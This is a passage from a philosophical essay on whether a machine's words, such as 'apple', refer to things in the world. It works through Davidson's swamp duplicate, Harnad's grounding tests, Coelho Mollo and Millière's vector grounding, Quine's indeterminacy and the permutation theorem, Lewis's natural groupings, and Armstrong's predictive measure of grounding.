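Suppose the machine converses well, points correctly, corrects itself and, as far as the tester can see, uses every word as she does. If it were a person, Davidson says, she could assume that it had come to use "dog" this way through experience of dogs. She can't assume this of a computer, because its makers may have given it a program and sensors that cause it to produce "That's a dog" when a dog is in range. Somebody's knowledge of dogs played a part in this, but perhaps not in a way that would allow the computer to mean anything by the sentence.

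Davidson illustrates the point with a speaker who has never seen or heard of a dog. The speaker grew up among creatures that look and behave exactly like dogs but are not dogs. Davidson calls these creatures cogs, but the speaker learnt to call them "dogs". When he first meets a real dog, he says "That's a dog". In Davidson's view, he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. (Davidson credits the argument to Putnam, and it is close to the case of water and XYZ.) The speaker now behaves just as someone who means dogs would, so a tester who watched only his present behaviour could not discover the difference.

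*Representation and Interpretation* contains a more extreme case. Lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produces an object physically identical to Davidson. It seems to recognise his friends and answers them in what sounds like English. Davidson holds that it has no thoughts at all, because it has no history. He says nobody can have a thought about "stars or squid or sawdust" unless the thought traces back to samples of them, and the duplicate has never encountered any. He doesn't object to its strange origin or to what it is made of, and he says in the same chapter that it would make no difference if people turned out to be made of silicon or reconstituted orange juice.

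Davidson says that one of two objects means something and the other doesn't, even though an interpreter could not tell them apart by anything they now do. This fits awkwardly with his view that Turing was right to make the ability of a human interpreter the only test of thought and meaning. He answered that a machine's meaning can still be discovered, but it "just takes longer". Either the tester watches until she has seen enough of a history, or someone tells her how the machine came to be as it is.

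If a tester spends a year with Davidson's lightning-made duplicate and a dog, the duplicate's word "dog" may come to be about dogs because it has encountered one, and she will have watched that history form. But watching won't tell her what the word meant on the first day. For that, she needs a record of where the duplicate came from. Davidson left it unclear how much history, and what kind, is necessary.

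Some philosophers think Davidson should not have required a particular history for having a concept. Ludwig says that to have a concept is to be disposed to use it in the right circumstances, and that how someone acquired the disposition doesn't matter. We check whether a child has the concept of a triangle by seeing what the child can do. Ludwig adds that Davidson's own method supports this, because an interpreter who knew all of a creature's dispositions to respond to its surroundings could already interpret it.

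Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts part of the requirement. He imagines a Robo-John who behaves exactly like a man called John but came together in a sandstorm. He agrees that Robo-John can't refer to Plato, because he has no causal connection with Plato, and is "shooting a blank" when he says "Plato was wise". But Kuczynski thinks this only deprives Robo-John of certain concepts. He argues that a brain kept alive in a vat could still dream and do mathematics, and that a duplicate of Einstein's brain would still be intelligent there. He thinks it could also have the concept of a leg, because that only requires knowing what legs do. He agrees with Davidson that giving the right answers does not by itself make a machine a thinker, but he disagrees that the missing causal connections are the reason.

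This is a good objection to Davidson's conclusion about thinking, but a much weaker one to his conclusion about reference, since Kuczynski concedes that Robo-John's "Plato" is empty. The objection also suggests that the need for a history may vary from word to word. If a spoon is whatever people use for stirring and eating soup, a machine that knew this might have the concept of a spoon without having encountered one. But "apple", like "water", names a natural kind, and the machine might still need a connection with apples to mean apples by the word.

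### Senses of its own

Harnad would test what the machine can do now. In *Vector Grounding?*, he distinguishes several levels of Turing test. T2, the familiar one, requires the machine to be indistinguishable from a person in what it can do with words. T3 adds what a robot could do, so the machine must also deal with the things its words refer to as capably as a person does. T4 also requires its internal workings to be indistinguishable from a brain's. Harnad means these as tests of a lifetime's capacity, so six trials with fruit would be a very small sample of T3.

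Harnad calls a word directly grounded if the speaker can recognise and manipulate what it refers to. Other words can be grounded indirectly, through descriptions made of words that are already grounded, so a speaker need not have handled everything it can talk about. In work on the structure of dictionaries, Harnad and his colleagues found that about 1,000 grounded words would be enough to define all the rest. If a tester gave each of these words the six trials that "apple" and its neighbours shared, she would need about 6,000 trials, and many of the words presumably would not name things that fit on a table. But she would not have to repeat the trials for the rest of the dictionary.

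In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a machine doesn't need senses for its words to refer to the world. The vectors are the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents words. They distinguish five kinds of connection that people call grounding. A representation may be connected to a thing in the world, to perceptions and movements represented in the same system, to other words, to what a conversational partner takes it to mean, or to facts in a database. They call the first kind referential grounding, and they think only this kind answers Harnad's original problem, because the others connect representations only to more representations.

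Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to show that rich sensory data is not enough for reference. They imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does. Developers fit it to millions of babies and later train a network to predict how each recording continues. The network's word for a football would be linked to the sight of the ball and the feel of kicking it. But, like a language model, the network would never have interacted with a football. It would have learnt from recordings of people's encounters with footballs, and Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these links do not amount to reference.

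They instead take their requirements from philosophical theories of how brain states can be about things. A state must carry information about the thing, as smoke does about fire, and the system must use that information. The state must also have acquired the function of carrying it, through learning or selection. Without a function, nothing could count as a mistake. When a visual cell that evolved to detect edges fires and there is no edge, that is a mistake, but smoke without fire is not, because smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire.

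Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model meets the condition about information because the people who wrote its training text were in contact with the world. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium either, and our word for it still refers. The condition about function is harder to meet. A model that has learnt only to predict text fails when it predicts the wrong word, whether or not the sentence is true. But developers usually train chat models further by having people rank their answers, partly for truthfulness, and adjusting the models towards the answers people prefer. They think this gives a model the function of saying what is true. A false statement about apples then counts as a misrepresentation of apples and not only as an unlikely string.

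It is doubtful whether the ranking gives the model quite this function. The people who rank the answers reward what they believe is true, so if they all believed a falsehood about Bramleys, the training would favour it. True answers and answers that seem true mostly coincide in training, as apples and red things did on the first table, so the record of rewards may not show which kind the model has the function of producing. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a model may have the function of producing true answers even if it often fails, just as a prey animal's alarm can have the function of signalling predators even though most alarms are false. But a false alarm doesn't help the animal survive, whereas an answer that only seems true earns as much reward as a true one.

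Harnad, who says he only skimmed the paper, replied that it misses the difference between direct and indirect grounding. Words can get their meaning from other words, but not "all the way down". A person blind from birth can learn a great deal about colour from sighted people, because the blind person can make sense of their descriptions using words already grounded in touch, sound and movement. A model trained only on text has no such words, so in Harnad's view its output has meaning only for us.

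People who have never encountered uranium have encountered metal, rock and illness, and Harnad would say they understand "uranium" by way of those, so the example doesn't settle this. A better test is Mandelkern and Linzen's Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen of text. If his "Peano" refers to Peano, then a word can refer even when its user has directly grounded hardly anything. Someone who shares the intuition that it does refer should doubt Harnad's requirement, at least as a requirement for reference. Harnad is also concerned with whether words mean anything to the machine, and a word might inherit its reference without meaning anything to the machine.

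The disagreement continues. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) still lists Coelho Mollo and Millière's view as one of several, alongside the view that utterances get their meaning from shared experience of the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what use referential grounding is if it isn't evidence of understanding. It would be quite useful to a tester who wants to know whether to expect apples or pears.

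These views lead to different verdicts on the lightning-made duplicate. It could pass T3 from its first minute, so by Harnad's standard its words would presumably be grounded at once. Coelho Mollo and Millière would presumably say that its words were not yet grounded, because nothing in the duplicate has learnt or evolved to do anything, and Davidson says outright that it means nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière would accept that the words of a text-only chatbot trained on human rankings can refer, but Harnad and Davidson would not.

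### Cameras, bodies and tools

There is some evidence about how taking in images as well as text affects a system's words. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments with small models whose input mixed symbols for things in an environment with symbols for words. The researchers traced how connections between the two kinds of symbol arose inside the models. They found similar trends with CHILDES, a collection of conversations with young children, and with a set of dialogues about pictures, and concluded that grounding can emerge in models that learn by predicting what comes next. But these connections are between items in the model's input, so by Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard they would still need a further link to the world.

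Pictures may also help with some words more than others. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) starts from the idea that training on images should help most with concrete words, such as "apple" as opposed to "justice", because the things they refer to have a more stable appearance. The paper also warns that "grounding" means different things depending on what a system perceives, whether it can interact, and how researchers evaluate it. A tester therefore learns little from a report that a system has grounded language until she knows which meaning is intended.

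Triangulation depends a good deal on whether the system is looking at a stored photograph or through a live camera. A user and a chatbot discussing an uploaded picture of an apple are in the position of Ludwig's television viewers. The picture is a cause of what they both say, and so is the apple it shows, which may no longer exist. With a live camera, the tester can separate these candidate causes by covering the apple, cutting it or swapping it for a wax one while the system watches.

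With a robot body, a machine can act on what the tester says, and both can see the result. If the tester asks for an apple and the robot brings a pear, either can try to correct the mistake. Davidson's argument requires that the machine perceive many of the things we perceive and that we see it doing so. The machine doesn't have to look human for that, though Davidson thought it would have to resemble a person in important physical ways. He also regarded thought as a matter of degree. On that view, a robot with a camera but no sense of smell could share our meaning of "apple" fairly well and our meaning of "ripe" less well.

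How a robot learns can raise the problem of the cogs again. Suppose developers train a robot to pick apples entirely in a computer simulation, then put it to work in an orchard. By Davidson's reasoning about the cogs, its word "apple" refers to simulated apples, so it is wrong every time it calls a real one an apple. This seems too harsh, because the developers built the simulation so that the robot could handle real fruit. If the purpose of the training helps determine what the word refers to, the word could have referred to real apples from the start. Even if the robot picked every apple in the orchard correctly, the tester could not tell from that which account was right.

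Systems that act through a computer share another part of the world with us. When such a system moves a file into a folder, the tester can also see both on the screen, so she can check its use of "file" and "folder" about as well as a human colleague's. Checking "apple" takes more steps. The system might place an order with a greengrocer, and she could wait for the delivery and look in the bag. If she instead connects the system to a practice copy of the greengrocer's website, it may behave in exactly the same way, but no apples will arrive. She then has to decide whether its order was about real apples, which she can't determine from the screen alone.

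Davidson required a machine to have learnt from its dealings with the world, and watching it act does not supply that history. In one respect, current systems make the history harder to acquire. If a system's weights stay fixed after training and it keeps no record of what happens to it, a tester who watches it for a year will see the same dispositions on the last day as on the first, however many apples it has encountered in between. A system that keeps notes between sessions, or whose developers retrain it on its own experience, is better placed to meet Davidson's requirement.

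The tester's other option is to find out where the machine came from, which may be easier than it would be for the duplicate in the swamp. Developers can keep a far more detailed record of the text, pictures and rankings that went into a model than anyone could give of a person's childhood. But the tester would have to persuade the developers to show her the record, and trust them that it was complete.

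## Why a verdict about reference depends on an interpretation

A tester could rearrange the fruit on a table in any way she liked and still not find out whether a robot's "apple" refers to apples or to parts still joined to an apple. The American philosopher W. V. Quine made this difficulty famous in 1960 with the story of a linguist translating an unknown language. He thought no amount of evidence about what people say and do would remove it. If he was right, the tester's report that the robot's "apple" refers to apples depends partly on how she has chosen to translate the robot's other words.

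### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Quine's linguist has no interpreter, no dictionary and no related language to work from. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a provisional translation. To test it, he asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and sees whether the speaker agrees. But he first has to guess which of the replies "evet" and "yok" means yes. He can do this by repeating the speaker's own remarks back to him and noting which reply the speaker usually gives.

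Suppose the speaker agrees to "Gavagai?" in just those situations in which an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?" The two then match as sentences, but it doesn't follow that "gavagai" and "rabbit" match as words. "Gavagai" could refer to undetached rabbit parts, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part and a rabbit stage, so the speaker would agree in the same situations whichever the word referred to. As with the apple, pointing doesn't settle which one it is.

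The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its tail, and ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The speaker should say yes if gavagais are rabbits and no if they are rabbit parts. But to ask this, the linguist must first decide which local words mean "the same as". If those words mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", the speaker will say yes even if gavagais are parts. The rival translation changes several words at once, and the changes cancel out in complete sentences.

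The tester has the same trouble with her robot. Suppose she asks how many apples are on the table and it answers "one". Since a single apple has many parts, this rules out the robot's word "apple" referring to apple parts, but only if she has translated "how many" correctly. The robot's "How many apples are there?" might mean "How many whole fruits do these apple parts make up?" Finding a state inside the machine that occurs whenever an apple is in view would not settle the question, since that state would also occur whenever an apple part is in view.

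In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2008) describes these alternatives, from Quine's *Word and Object*, as the basis of Quine's "argument from below", which concludes that there is no fact of the matter about how such words refer. Quine still thought some translations were better than others. He held that the more directly a sentence responds to what is going on around the speaker, the less its acceptable translations can differ. The linguist can be fairly sure that "Gavagai" as a complete remark reports the presence of a rabbit, but much less sure what the word contributes to longer sentences.

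### Moving every word at once

Rival interpretations such as rabbit parts and rabbit stages took some ingenuity to find, but another of Quine's arguments produces them mechanically. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls it Quine's favourite. It uses a proxy function, which assigns each thing a stand-in, or proxy, and never assigns the same proxy to two things. For example, each thing's proxy might be the rest of the universe. We can then reinterpret "apple" to apply to the proxies of apples, "red" to apply to the proxies of red things, and so on. "The apple is red" is now about everything in the universe except the apple, but it is true in exactly the same circumstances as before.

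The permutation theorem relies on the same idea. Putnam used it in the book that contains his Turing Test for Reference. A permutation rearranges a collection, as when people at a dinner table change seats. According to the theorem, if we permute the things a language is about and reinterpret its names and predicates to match, every sentence keeps its truth value.

For example, suppose an apple rests on a plate and the plate rests on a table. A small language has the names "Alf" for the apple and "Bet" for the plate, the predicate "is edible" and the relation "rests on". Let the permutation replace the apple with the plate, the plate with the table, and the table with the apple.

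| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Alf" | the apple | the plate |
| "Bet" | the plate | the table |
| "is edible" | applies to the apple | applies to the plate |
| "rests on" | relates apple to plate, and plate to table | relates plate to table, and table to apple |

"Alf is edible" was true because "Alf" referred to the apple and "is edible" applied to it. The sentence is still true, because "Alf" now refers to the plate and "is edible" now applies to the plate. "Alf rests on Bet" is also still true, and "Bet is edible" and "Bet rests on Alf" are still false.

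To prove this for every sentence of the language, write p(x) for the object that replaces x:

1. A name that referred to x now refers to p(x). The predicate applies to p(x) exactly if it used to apply to x, and the relation holds between p(x) and p(y) exactly if it used to hold between x and y. So every sentence that combines names with the predicate or the relation keeps its truth value.
2. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts. If the parts keep theirs, so does the whole.
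3. "Something rests on Bet" is true if at least one object stands in the relation to whatever "Bet" refers to. An object x did so under the ordinary interpretation exactly if p(x) does so under the permuted one. As x ranges over the three objects, p(x) ranges over all three as well, so there is such an object in both cases or in neither. "Everything" works the same way.

Longer sentences come from repeating steps 2 and 3, so they keep their truth values too. The proof does not depend on there being only three objects. Nelson (1997), in *Proxy functions, truth and reference*, notes that Quine's version can be formulated exactly using Tarski's definition of truth.

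The construction also works for situations that never arise. If the plate had been on top of the apple, we could have applied the same permutation, and again every sentence would have kept its truth value. The two interpretations therefore give each sentence the same truth conditions, even though they assign every name a different referent. In the robin case, by contrast, a difference in reference eventually led to a disagreement about eggs.

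The permutation theorem also differs from "gavagai" in that "is the same thing as" can keep its ordinary meaning, because a permutation never replaces two different things with the same thing. Rabbits don't pair off one to one with rabbit parts, since each rabbit has many parts, so the linguist's rival translation had to change "the same as" too.

### What happens if some words stay fixed

Under the permuted interpretation, "rests on" relates the table to the apple, although the table is not resting on the apple. Suppose we rule this out by requiring "rests on" to apply to exactly the pairs in which one object really rests on the other. A permutation is then acceptable only if it turns each pair that fits this description into a pair that also does. Mathematicians call such a permutation a symmetry, or automorphism, of the structure.

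The three objects, an apple, a plate and a table, have six permutations, including the one that maps each object to itself. All six preserve the truth values of sentences if we can reinterpret every word to match. But if the interpretation of "rests on" has to stay fixed, only the permutation that changes nothing still works. The apple is the only object that rests on something and has nothing resting on it, and the table is the only one that supports something and rests on nothing. Each must therefore map to itself, which means the plate must too.

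Whether a fixed relation is enough to identify the things it relates depends on the pattern it makes. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, gives the example of four people. A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other pairs are strangers. If we picture them sitting in a ring, eight of the 24 permutations preserve the pattern, because we can rotate the ring or flip it over. Somebody who knew only the pattern could not tell which of the four was A.

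A less regular group can have no symmetry at all. Suppose Ann, Bill and Cath all know one another, Ann also knows Dan, Dan also knows Eve, and Bill also knows Fred. Of the 720 permutations of these six people, only the one that leaves everybody in place preserves this pattern. Eve, for example, is the only person who has just one acquaintance and whose acquaintance knows just two people. If we know what "knows" means and who knows whom, we can work out whom each name refers to.

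The world is presumably much more like the group of six than like the ring, so the permutation argument depends mostly on being free to reinterpret relations. If the tester could hold just one sufficiently irregular relation fixed, she might be able to work out what a great many words refer to. But she needs a reason for holding it fixed.

Newman's paper shows why she needs an interpretation. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. On this view, we know that some relation among unperceived things forms a certain pattern, but not which relation it is. Newman objected that this tells us hardly anything except how many things there are. We can pair any six objects in a kitchen drawer with Ann, Bill and the others, and count two objects as related if the corresponding people know each other. The objects then have the same structure as the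 group. In all, 720 different relations among the six objects have this pattern, one for each way of pairing them with the people, so learning that some relation has it tells us only that there are six objects.

Newman argued against dismissing a relation invented in this way as unreal. Once things have names, we can easily define relations that are more than arbitrary lists of pairs, such as "is denoted by a letter from a different alphabet". Russell's defender would have to say that these relations are trivial and that the one science discovers is important. But Newman could see no way to compare their importance if we know only which things the relations connect. He concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, and suggested calling it "causal proximity".

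### Whether causes can fix reference

Putnam applied the same kind of argument to language. In *Putnam's Paradox*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1984) credits Newman with anticipating it, and explains it with a detective who uses the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. This works because the detective's other words already refer to things. Suppose instead that we tried to give all our words their reference at once, by letting them refer to whatever would make everything we say true. Nearly any world with enough things in it would contain suitable referents, and there would be countless ways to assign them. A complete theory of the world could then hardly be false unless it was inconsistent or got the number of things wrong. Lewis found this incredible, and concluded that something besides the truth of what we say must limit what our words refer to.

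Causation is an obvious candidate for what settles reference. Williams (2007), in *The price of inscrutability*, considers arguments that no fact settles whether "London" refers to the English city or to Sydney. Most people would probably object that London, not Sydney, gave rise to our use of the name. Similarly, apples, not lighthouses, cause the robot to say "apple".

Putnam replied that a theory of reference also consists of words. We could add the sentence "'Apple' refers to what causes people to say 'apple'" to our other beliefs, but Putnam called such an addition "just more theory", because we can reinterpret "causes" and "refers" along with all our other words so that the sentence is true under the permuted interpretation.

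Lewis thought this confused two requirements. We could require an interpretation to make a sentence about causes true, or we could require it to assign words to the things that actually cause their use. Whether it meets the second requirement depends on the causes themselves, not on what we say about them. The permuted interpretation of the plate and the table keeps everything we say about resting true, so it meets the first kind of requirement. But it fails the second kind, which is that "rests on" apply where one thing actually rests on another.

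A sceptic could keep asking what the words of each answer refer to, and Lewis admitted that nobody could win an argument under those rules, though the loser might still be right. He also thought that if we made words refer by deciding how they refer, any constraint on reference would be something we had said or thought, and Putnam's reply would succeed.

Lewis's reply seems right, but it rules out only some candidates for what a word refers to. If causes help fix reference, they rule out Sydney and lighthouses, and the tester can rule out others by replacing an apple with a photograph. But causes don't rule out undetached apple parts, for the reason Ostertag gave about water and the oxygen in it.

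### Natural groupings

Lewis looked for the missing constraint in the things that words could refer to. The world contains far more collections of things than anyone would ever want to talk about. Some are badly assorted, like his example of the coffee in his cup, the ink in the sentence he was writing, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Others, such as all pieces of silver, have something objective in common. Lewis proposed that natural groupings like these are more eligible to be what words refer to, and that the correct interpretation best balances the eligibility of the referents against making what people say come out true. Philosophers now call this view reference magnetism, because it treats natural groupings as if they attracted words.

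Lewis's proposal deals fairly well with arbitrary permutations and with "grue". A permuted interpretation shuffles what words refer to, so that "apple" might apply to an unrelated mix of things, such as a lighthouse and a moon of Jupiter. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Until that date, no object the tester presents could show whether the robot's "green" means green or grue. In both cases, Lewis would say that the ordinary grouping is more natural and therefore gives the better interpretation.

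Putnam called this talk of privileged classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding", and Lewis saw nothing wrong with sounding medieval. A more serious question is whether the world contains the privileged classes that Lewis needs. Van Fraassen's *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), which shares its title with Lewis's paper, calls the position "anti-nominalism" because it requires that classes exist and that some are natural and others arbitrary.

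Newman had already thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic, unanalysable quality. Lewis answers this by letting physics discover the most natural properties and ranking the rest by how long a chain of definitions connects them to those. This gives him the means of comparison that Newman couldn't find. But Newman also pointed out that anyone with such a ranking would still have to show that the privileged relations couldn't together produce every possible pattern. If they could, we would again learn hardly anything from knowing that a privileged relation had a certain pattern.

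Even if Lewis is right, his proposal doesn't solve the problem of "gavagai". He says in a footnote that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. His proposal also might not settle what a machine means if it has learnt to sort fruit by a texture people don't notice. Apples may be the more natural grouping, but the texture might fit slightly better with what the machine says. Lewis thought the trade-off between naturalness and fit was vague, so there might be no definite answer.

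### Charity

An interpreter relies on what people are likely to believe. If somebody answers a question with "Yes and no", we assume that they have taken the question in two senses, not that they accept a contradiction. Quine gave this example and held that if a translation makes people sound very silly, it is more likely that the translation is bad than that the people are so silly. The principle of charity is the general rule that an interpreter should read speakers as mostly consistent and mostly right about their surroundings.

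The term comes from the philosopher N. L. Wilson, who proposed that a name refers to whatever makes the most of the speaker's statements true. This works well for the woman in Boston, whose remarks about the robin's blue eggs are true of the American bird and false of the English one. But it would wrongly make "Peano", as used by Mandelkern and Linzen's Luke, refer to Gödel.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical object, including his history, and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis is asking how the physical facts about Karl determine the rest, to the extent that anything does, rather than proposing a practical method. In his more careful version of charity, Karl should believe roughly what we would have believed with his evidence and training, including any mistakes we would have made.

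Lewis's principle works better for interpreting a machine than assuming that it agrees with us. Suppose a frost kills an orchard after a language model's training ends, and the model still describes the trees as healthy. An interpreter who wanted as many of its statements as possible to be true might suppose that it meant other trees. Lewis's principle lets her say that it means the dead trees and that its information is out of date.

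Charity is only one of Lewis's six constraints. Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and what he is disposed to say should normally reveal what he believes. He should generally try to speak truly and expect the people he talks with to do the same. A finite and preferably simple set of rules should generate the meanings of his sentences, and his beliefs should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours. Lewis took these constraints from a common-sense theory of persons, and a machine might meet some of them much better than others. For example, a chatbot may follow the rules of English perfectly even if it does very little that would require us to attribute desires to it.

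Lewis later thought he had put the problem too individualistically. The first of his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) is headed "Karl and others of his kind". It's usually obvious who the others are for a person, but for a language model they could be other copies of it, other models, or the people who wrote the text it learnt from. An interpreter who looked at those people would probably find it much easier to read the model's "apple" as a word for apples than one who looked only at other models.

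A tester can also be too charitable. If a robot calls pears apples, the tester could decide that its "apple" means "apple or pear" and so treat it as infallible. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, makes a related objection to Davidson's view that interpretation must be charitable. If Davidson were right, McGinn argues, the traditional doubts about whether there is an external world or whether other people have minds could not arise, which he considers absurd.

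The principle of charity gives no reason to prefer the ordinary interpretation to a permuted one. It favours interpretations that make the speaker's sentences true or at least reasonable, and the permuted interpretation gives every sentence the same truth conditions. In *The Price of Inscrutability*, Williams sets out the general argument with the premises that only facts about whole sentences constrain the interpretation of words, and that many different assignments of reference agree about whole sentences. It follows that what the words refer to is indeterminate. The permutation theorem supports the second premise, so anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has to deny the first, as those who appeal to causes or natural groupings do.

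In 1974, Lewis thought it hopeless to deny that the truth conditions of sentences leave the meanings of words open. But he refused to accept that Karl's beliefs, desires or the truth conditions themselves were open in the same way. If someone proved that two different sets of beliefs, desires and truth conditions fitted all the constraints perfectly, he said, it would only prove that we hadn't found all the constraints.

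### Temperature scales

Davidson accepted that the reference of words was indeterminate but thought this was harmless. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and at 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody infers that its freezing point is indeterminate. In another of his examples, 1, 2 and 3 represent how much somebody values three options. −17, −2 and 13 would represent this just as well, because the options come in the same order and the middle one is still halfway between the others. Davidson thought that rival schemes of reference likewise record the same facts in different ways. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, quotes Davidson's description of reference as "a theoretical construct, whose function is exhausted in stating the truth-conditions for sentences".

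This is consistent with Davidson's view that the speaker who learnt the word "dog" among cogs is mistaken about real dogs. That speaker's history changes the truth conditions of his sentences, whereas the differences Davidson considered harmless leave the truth conditions of every sentence unchanged.

The tester has to interpret all of the machine's words by the same scheme, just as a cook has to use the same temperature scale as the recipe. Either scale would work, but a recipe that calls for an oven at 180 degrees Celsius goes badly wrong if the cook sets the dial to 180 Fahrenheit. If the tester interprets the machine's "apple" by one scheme and its "red" by another, she will often think that a true sentence is false.

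She could also make the mistake when comparing two speakers. If she reads her own words in the ordinary way and the machine's according to the permuted scheme, she and the machine will seem to be talking about different things, even if they agree about every sentence and the machine brings an apple whenever she asks for one. If she uses the same scheme for both, their words will refer to the same things, whichever scheme it is. Similarly, we can check whether two rooms are equally warm in either Fahrenheit or Celsius, as long as we use the same scale for both.

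Some people will think the comparison fails because physicists can explain what the two scales both measure, temperature, without mentioning either scale. It is hard to say what fact the ordinary and permuted schemes both record, apart from the truth conditions of sentences. Davidson would answer that there is no other fact, but someone who is certain that her word "apple" refers to apples, and not to everything in the universe except an apple, will probably feel that Davidson has left something out.

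### Unknown, or nothing to know

The view that a verdict about reference is relative to an interpretation can mean either that the tester can't find out which interpretation is right or that, after a certain point, there is nothing more to find out. Quine's older phrase, "inscrutability of reference", suggests the first. Nimtz (2005) points out that this is misleading, since Quine and Davidson were not making a claim about the limits of our knowledge, and that Quine himself said "indeterminacy" would have been a better word.

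Suppose there is a fact about what the machine's words refer to, but the tester may be unable to discover it. This could be so if reference depended on the machine's causal history or on which groupings in the world were natural. She could then be wrong about whether its words were about the same world as ours, even if she had observed everything the machine did. She should treat her verdict as a hypothesis, and she would have reason to look for other kinds of evidence, such as records of the machine's training.

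If there is no further fact, she can't be wrong in this way. Once she knows in which circumstances each of the machine's sentences is true, she has nothing left to discover about whether "apple" refers to apples or to undetached apple parts. Quine held that asking what a word refers to makes sense only relative to a background language, which for the tester is English. When she reports that the machine's "apple" refers to apples, she is reporting that the obvious translation works. Some translations are still bad, such as one that repeatedly renders the machine's sentences as "Apples are a kind of fish."

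According to interpretationism, meaning itself depends on interpretation. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, defines it as the view that the best semantic theory fixes the facts about meaning. If one interpretation of the machine's words is better than all the others, there is a fact about what they refer to, and if several tie for best, there presumably isn't. Much then depends on what makes an interpretation good. Lewis would include the naturalness of the referents, while Stuart Armstrong's test is how well the interpretation helps someone predict the world.

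According to PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, Putnam thought metaphysical realism implied that reference is radically indeterminate, and he found this result so unacceptable that he took it to refute metaphysical realism. A metaphysical realist, in Putnam's sense, believes that even an ideal theory, one that passed every test we could ever devise, might be false.

The choice between these views matters less than one might expect for the working standard of shared reference. If a difference in reference leaves the truth conditions of every sentence unchanged, it could never cause someone who asked for apples to get pears. But a tester can at least hope to discover differences like the one between the two robins.

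This applies to people as much as to machines, because the permutation theorem doesn't depend on what the speaker is made of. We translate other English speakers' "apple" as our own "apple", which Quine called homophonic translation, but we could use a permuted scheme instead if we made compensating changes elsewhere. We can't even rule out such schemes for our own words by insisting that "apple" refers to apples, because that sentence is also true under a permuted interpretation. So anyone who uses the theorem to argue that a machine's words don't refer to anything in particular has to say the same about people's words.

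How much an interpreter can reasonably take for granted may still depend on the speaker. Quine observed that when the linguist settles on "rabbit", he assumes that the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for parts or stages of rabbits. This assumption is safe enough with another human. It has some support with a model trained on human text, because the model learnt its words from people who counted whole rabbits and rarely counted undetached parts. If a machine had developed its own symbols without contact with human language, the tester would have little reason to assume that they divided the world up as our words do.

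## Grounding measured by how well an interpreter can predict the world

A tester can find out how much she learns by reading a robot's "apple" as a word for apples, even if nothing settles whether it refers to apples or to undetached apple parts. Suppose the robot reports apples in the shed on twenty different days, and she finds some there each time. She then has a reliable way of finding apples, whatever else may be true of the robot. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed in a series of online posts treating the symbol grounding problem as a practical matter of this kind. He asks what a system's symbols are grounded as, and in what contexts, rather than whether they are grounded.

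### A thermostat in the sun

Armstrong gave his first definition in a 2018 post, *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*. Within a given set of environments, a variable inside a system is a symbol for some feature of the world if knowing the variable lets someone predict the feature well.

One of the measures he suggested is conditional entropy, which is how much information the predictor still lacks, on average, after learning the variable. Suppose a room is hot half the time and cold half the time. Somebody who can't see into it lacks one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a thermostat in the room is always right, anyone who reads it has nothing left to learn. If it is right nine times in ten, hot or cold, the reader still lacks

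−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the thermostat has supplied about 0.53. If it is right only half the time, the reader still lacks the whole bit.

Armstrong included the set of environments because, when one person describes a situation in which a system gets things right, another often thinks of one in which it goes wrong and concludes that it never really understood. Searle denies that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature, and Armstrong says the underlying problem is that the thermostat's internal variable is a poor guide to temperature outside a narrow range of conditions.

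Armstrong compares the thermostat with a careful person who has thermometers and with an imaginary superintelligent robot that badly wants the right answer. In a laboratory, all three agree. In an ordinary house, the sun may fall on the thermostat's sensor, or somebody may replace the wire between the sensor and the thermostat. The thermostat then gets the temperature wrong but still registers the current in the wire correctly, so Armstrong thinks "current" is a better description of what it measures. A person would move the thermometer into the shade. A rather stupid adversary could fool the thermostat, but the person and the robot would protect their measurements. A very clever adversary could fool the person too, and Armstrong expects some environment would fool even the robot.

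It would be odd to say that the person's word "temperature" began to refer to something else when the clever adversary arrived. Armstrong is unsure about this case, but points out that the right information might correct the person's mistake, whereas no information would correct the thermostat's. Testers could use this difference, which seems helpful. If a robot calls a wax apple an apple, the tester can tell it the apple is wax and see whether it changes its answer.

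The measure also depends on the reader. A thermostat that was always wrong would be as good a symbol for temperature as one that was always right, because its reader could reverse each reading. Only her interpretation would determine whether to call the readings mistakes.

A commenter on the post objected that Armstrong had assumed what he needed to explain by starting from variables. A child knows what to do with a cup long before it has a word for one. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain how concepts arise at all, because the definition starts with a feature of the world that the interpreter can already identify. It only measures how well the system's variables match her concepts.

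### Who is in the room

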